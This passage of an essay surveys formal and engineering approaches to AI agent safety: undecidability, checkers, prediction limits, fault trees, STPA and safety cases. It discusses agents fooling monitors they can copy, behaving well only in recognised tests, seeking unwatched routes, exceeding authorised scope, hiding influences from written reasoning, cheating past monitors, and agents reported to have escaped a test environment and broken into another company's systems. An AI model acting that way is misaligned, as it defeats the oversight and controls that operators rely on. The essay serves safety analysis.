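This reply shows that proofs are possible in principle, but not that anyone can find one for the agents people want to use. CSER accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a language model with external memory can run any program, so developers should have to show that a particular system is predictable before deploying it.

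Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe. They also propose a filter that uses a program they call a judge function to decide whether each output is acceptable, and replaces unacceptable outputs with harmless ones. The filter works only if the model always produces an output. Ordinary neural networks do, because they perform a fixed number of calculations. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains that this guarantee can disappear when a developer runs the network in a loop as an agent. Limiting the number of steps restores the guarantee.

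With such a limit, a checker could in principle test every input, but there would be far too many. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. An agent that stops after 1,000 commands may also have already started a program on another computer, which the limit doesn't cover. Melo and colleagues accept that the hardest part is defining the judge function, which is again the problem of specifying harm.

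### A robot that defies its checker

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, be trusted and reason at human level all at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, although it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

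In a corridor version of the proof, the robot asks an accurate checker whether the robot's own program is harmless. If the checker answers "harmless", the robot drives down the stairs, and otherwise it does nothing. An accurate checker can't answer "harmless", because that answer would make the robot fall. So the robot does nothing and is in fact harmless. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that the robot is harmless, but the checker can never give that answer.

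Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for a checker that gives probabilities accurate to within 0.25. For any such checker that always finishes, there is a program that stops with probability at least 0.99 but for which the checker never gives an answer. Both results apply to any kind of AI system.

The results matter less for safety than the abstract definitions suggest. A checker that answers "don't know" harms nobody. The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since a single contrived failure disqualifies a system. A person would fail a similar test, such as judging the sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true." If Alice never says anything false, she can't say that it is true, although everybody else can see that it is. Few people would conclude from this that Alice lacks human-level intelligence.

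Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their results concern the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of useful problems. More speculatively, they suggest that general-purpose systems might in practice encounter programs that refer to those systems. A similar practical risk is that an agent with a copy of its monitor could test plans until it found a harmful one that the monitor would approve, so developers have a reason to keep the monitor out of the agent's reach.

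*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão et al., 2026) uses undecidability to argue that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible. It recommends a population of agents with different aims, so that no single agent can dominate. In its experiment, language models debated ten ethical topics, and openly available models changed their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The experiment shows that some models are easier to influence than others, but not that a mixture of misaligned agents would protect anybody. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, engineers may still be able to prove narrower properties, such as that an agent can't leave a network.

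### Complexity and prediction

Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, argues that any generally intelligent agent must be a complex adaptive system, meaning that its behaviour emerges from many interacting parts and changes with experience. Its environment is also complex, and the agent's own actions change it. Nobody can therefore list every situation the agent will meet or predict what it will do in each. Because its values may change as it learns, tests before release can't guarantee its later behaviour. The most Minai expects is "bounded alignment", or behaviour that is almost always acceptable to almost everybody.

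Unpredictable behaviour can still have predictable limits. An engineer can calculate how strong a gas cylinder has to be without predicting the path of every molecule inside it. Similar limits are much harder to find for an agent that works through language, because a message can cause harm by persuading somebody to act.

Minai's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of general intelligence as the ability of an autonomous agent to exploit its environment on its own behalf. He expects such an agent to have drives, including self-preservation. Developers might instead build less autonomous systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties that developers can limit. For example, a car that drove better than any person would be autonomous and intelligent, but would pose a negligible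 risk of escaping human control because it could do little else. The Consensus also warns that combinations of safe requests can be unsafe, so limits on each system may not be enough.

The argument depends very little on architecture. Minai thinks every general agent will learn a world model, whether or not designers build one in. Designers could stop any agent from learning after its tests, which would keep its values from changing but might also make it less general. LeCun's fixed cost function would similarly keep a planner's basic drives from changing, but the planner's behaviour could still change if its world model kept learning.

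Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus on the "prediction problem", the difficulty of knowing in advance what an AI system will do. They consider it more basic than alignment, because nobody can tell whether a system's goals are good without predicting how it will act on them. They also suspect that it has no solution. They reason that an intelligent agent can't know for certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. If a simple algorithm could predict whether the agent would choose to do harm, the agent could run it and know its decision before weighing the reasons, so no such algorithm can exist.

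They accept that the argument rules out only prediction with certainty. People often predict their own choices with high probability, for instance that they won't eat ice cream tonight. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that probabilistic prediction will help, and cite Conant and Ashby's theorem to argue that any system that controls an AI would need to be as complex as the AI. The theorem doesn't support this, because it requires only that the regulator act without randomness, as Richens and colleagues showed. The corridor shield controls a robot of any complexity by checking which cell the robot is in.

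The shield also shows that people can sometimes guarantee safety without predicting a decision. An engineer can know that the robot won't pass cell 1, even if the robot can't predict which way it will go.

Unlike Minai's argument, this one depends on architecture. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that the prediction problem would not arise if they knew the hard-wired utility function that defines an agent's goals. They call such functions "a technological fantasy" because today's most promising systems learn their goals during training. LeCun's planner, however, would have a hard-wired utility function.

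They concede too much, because a planner's choices also depend on its predictions. The corridor robot with a fixed guardrail cost kept going at cell 1 when its model underestimated the chance of a slip. An engineer would therefore have to examine the model as well as the goal.

### Fault trees and probabilities

In other industries, engineers manage dangerous machines without a complete proof of safety. They look for ways an accident could happen, estimate how likely each is, and add safeguards. This is harder for AI. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), no existing technique could provide quantitative guarantees about the safety of advanced general-purpose systems.

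A fault tree starts with an accident and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a company authorises an agent to repair one program and access no other system. An accident happens if the agent tries to access another system, the access controls fail to block it and the monitor misses it. If the chances of these failures on each task are 1 in 100, 1 in 50 and 1 in 10, and the failures are independent, the chance of an accident is 1 in 50,000 per task.

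Independence is a reasonable assumption for two valves that wear out separately, but a poor one for an agent that looks for weaknesses. If the agent tries 50 routes, each with an independent 1-in-50 chance of being open, there is a 64% chance that at least one is open, and the accident rate rises to about one in 1,600 tasks. If the agent also finds a route that the monitor doesn't watch, the rate rises to about one in 160.

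Probabilistic risk assessment combines such calculations with estimates of how much harm each accident would do and how uncertain the figures are. A 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, led by Norman Rasmussen, made the method well known. For AI agents, the uncertainty can be very large.

Suppose analysts think the agent exceeds its authority on either 1 task in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and consider the two rates equally likely. They run 1,000 tests, and the agent never exceeds its authority. At the higher rate, the chance of this result would be only about 1 in 23,000, so the lower rate looks almost certain. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the agent recognises tests and behaves well in all of them. The higher rate still has about a 10% chance of being correct, and more tests of the same kind won't reduce that chance, so the analysts need evidence about why the agent behaved well.

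### One hazard in a model-based agent

Some accidents happen even though no part breaks. NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such problems. An analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, and draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. The analyst then asks when each command would be unsafe, and what could cause a controller to give it then.

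For the repair agent, the hazard is that it acts outside its authorised scope. A command might change a system the agent has no permission to touch, run without the agent asking for approval, use a permission after somebody has withdrawn it, or leave a process running after the task ends.

Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder to free disk space. The folder contains a link to a drive that holds the company's payroll records, and the command will delete those too. STPA treats every controller as having a process model, which represents what it controls, and a rule for choosing commands. In a model-based agent, the analyst can look for a separate part corresponding to each.

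The agent's world model might wrongly predict that the command will delete only temporary files. The analyst can test the model on other folders that contain links and compare its predictions with what happens in a copy of the system.

Alternatively, the prediction might be correct but the cost function wrong. If the function counts only failed tests and time, losing the payroll records will not affect the score. The analyst can score two predicted states, one with the records and one without. Equal scores would reveal the mistake before the agent deleted anything.

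The analyst can also read the agent's plan and the plans it rejected. If the chosen plan has a cost of 5.0 and a plan that deletes the records has a cost of 5.1, the agent chose safely, but only by a narrow margin. A small error in either prediction could reverse the choice, and a record of the agent's actions alone wouldn't show how close the choice was.

These checks work only if people can understand the model's states. They also miss any planning that a neural network does internally, outside the official planner, as in Leela.

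### The same hazard without a separate model

If a language-model agent issues the same command, the analyst has no separate prediction to compare with the result and no cost function to test, so they must infer the cause from other evidence.

If an agent damages records by deleting a folder they depend on, testers can investigate why by repeating the task with a note that explains the dependency. If the agent now leaves the folder alone, it probably hadn't foreseen the damage. If it deletes the folder anyway, it may give the records too little weight. But the note might also have worked as an instruction, or made the agent more likely to recognise a test, so the experiment doesn't settle why the agent deleted the folder the first time.

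The training history may suggest an explanation. For example, the training tasks may have rewarded agents for freeing space but never included a linked folder, or agents may have earned rewards by using files they had no permission to open. Such records can show which behavior was rewarded, but not what the agent learned from it.

| Possible cause | Model-based agent | Model-less agent |
|---|---|---|
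| It didn't foresee the damage | Compare its prediction with the result | Explain the link and see whether it stops |
| It foresaw the damage but gave it too little weight | Score the predicted state with the cost function | Look for similar actions that earned rewards in training |
| It chose the damage as part of a plan | Read the plan and the rejected alternatives | Read its written reasoning, if there is any |

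Written reasoning is the closest thing to a planner's record, but it may leave out what influenced the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Hints may be an unusually difficult test, because a model can use one without working anything out in writing. Tomek Korbak and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models need to write out their reasoning for sufficiently hard tasks, so a monitor has a better chance of catching a complicated plan. They warn that further reinforcement learning or new architectures could take away this chance. Probes might provide more evidence, but researchers would first have to find the relevant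 representations.

The analysis also covers the people and software around the agent, where the two designs need much the same safeguards. If access controls block the payroll drive, neither agent can delete the records on it. An operator is also a controller who acts on beliefs about the system. If the operator wrongly believes the drive is blocked, nobody may be watching when the agent reaches it, so the analyst should ask what would reveal the mistake.

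STPA doesn't produce a probability, and analysts can miss causes. Minai's argument is a good reason to expect them to miss some for general-purpose agents. But a safeguard that blocks access to the drive protects it even if analysts haven't thought of every reason an agent might try to access it.

### Safety cases and the events of 2026

A safety case uses evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988.

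*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four types of argument that an AI system is safe: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the system would behave well even if it could cause one, or other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe. The argument from inability gets weaker as systems improve, and the argument from outside controls applies equally to model-based and model-less designs. A world model helps most with the argument that the agent would behave well, because the analyst can check the model's predictions and the agent's goal separately.

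A safety case can also give people false confidence. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because people assumed an aircraft with such a long record must be safe. AI developers could make the same mistake if they write their own safety cases after months without an accident.

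OpenAI has called for safety cases before frontier training runs. The timing matters because agents can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the environment where the company was testing them and broke into another company's systems. A safety case covering only the released product would not have addressed this hazard.

Before a training run, there is no trained agent to examine, so developers have to rely mainly on outside controls and evidence from earlier models. A model-based design has a small advantage if people write its cost function by hand, because they can test that function before training begins, though not the world model, which the agent still has to learn.

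OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became harder to monitor, which weakens the most direct evidence about why such an agent acts as it does. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, a monitor missed far more cheating when it couldn't read the agent's reasoning. The experiment tested an older agent and one kind of cheating, so it doesn't establish how much a monitor would miss with Astra. Still, the result is a reason for developers to retest monitors for each new model and not to base a safety case on written reasoning alone.

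Model-based agents could have a similar problem. If a planner works with abstract encodings, as V-JEPA 2 does, people can read its plans only through a decoder, and the decoder may leave out the detail that matters.
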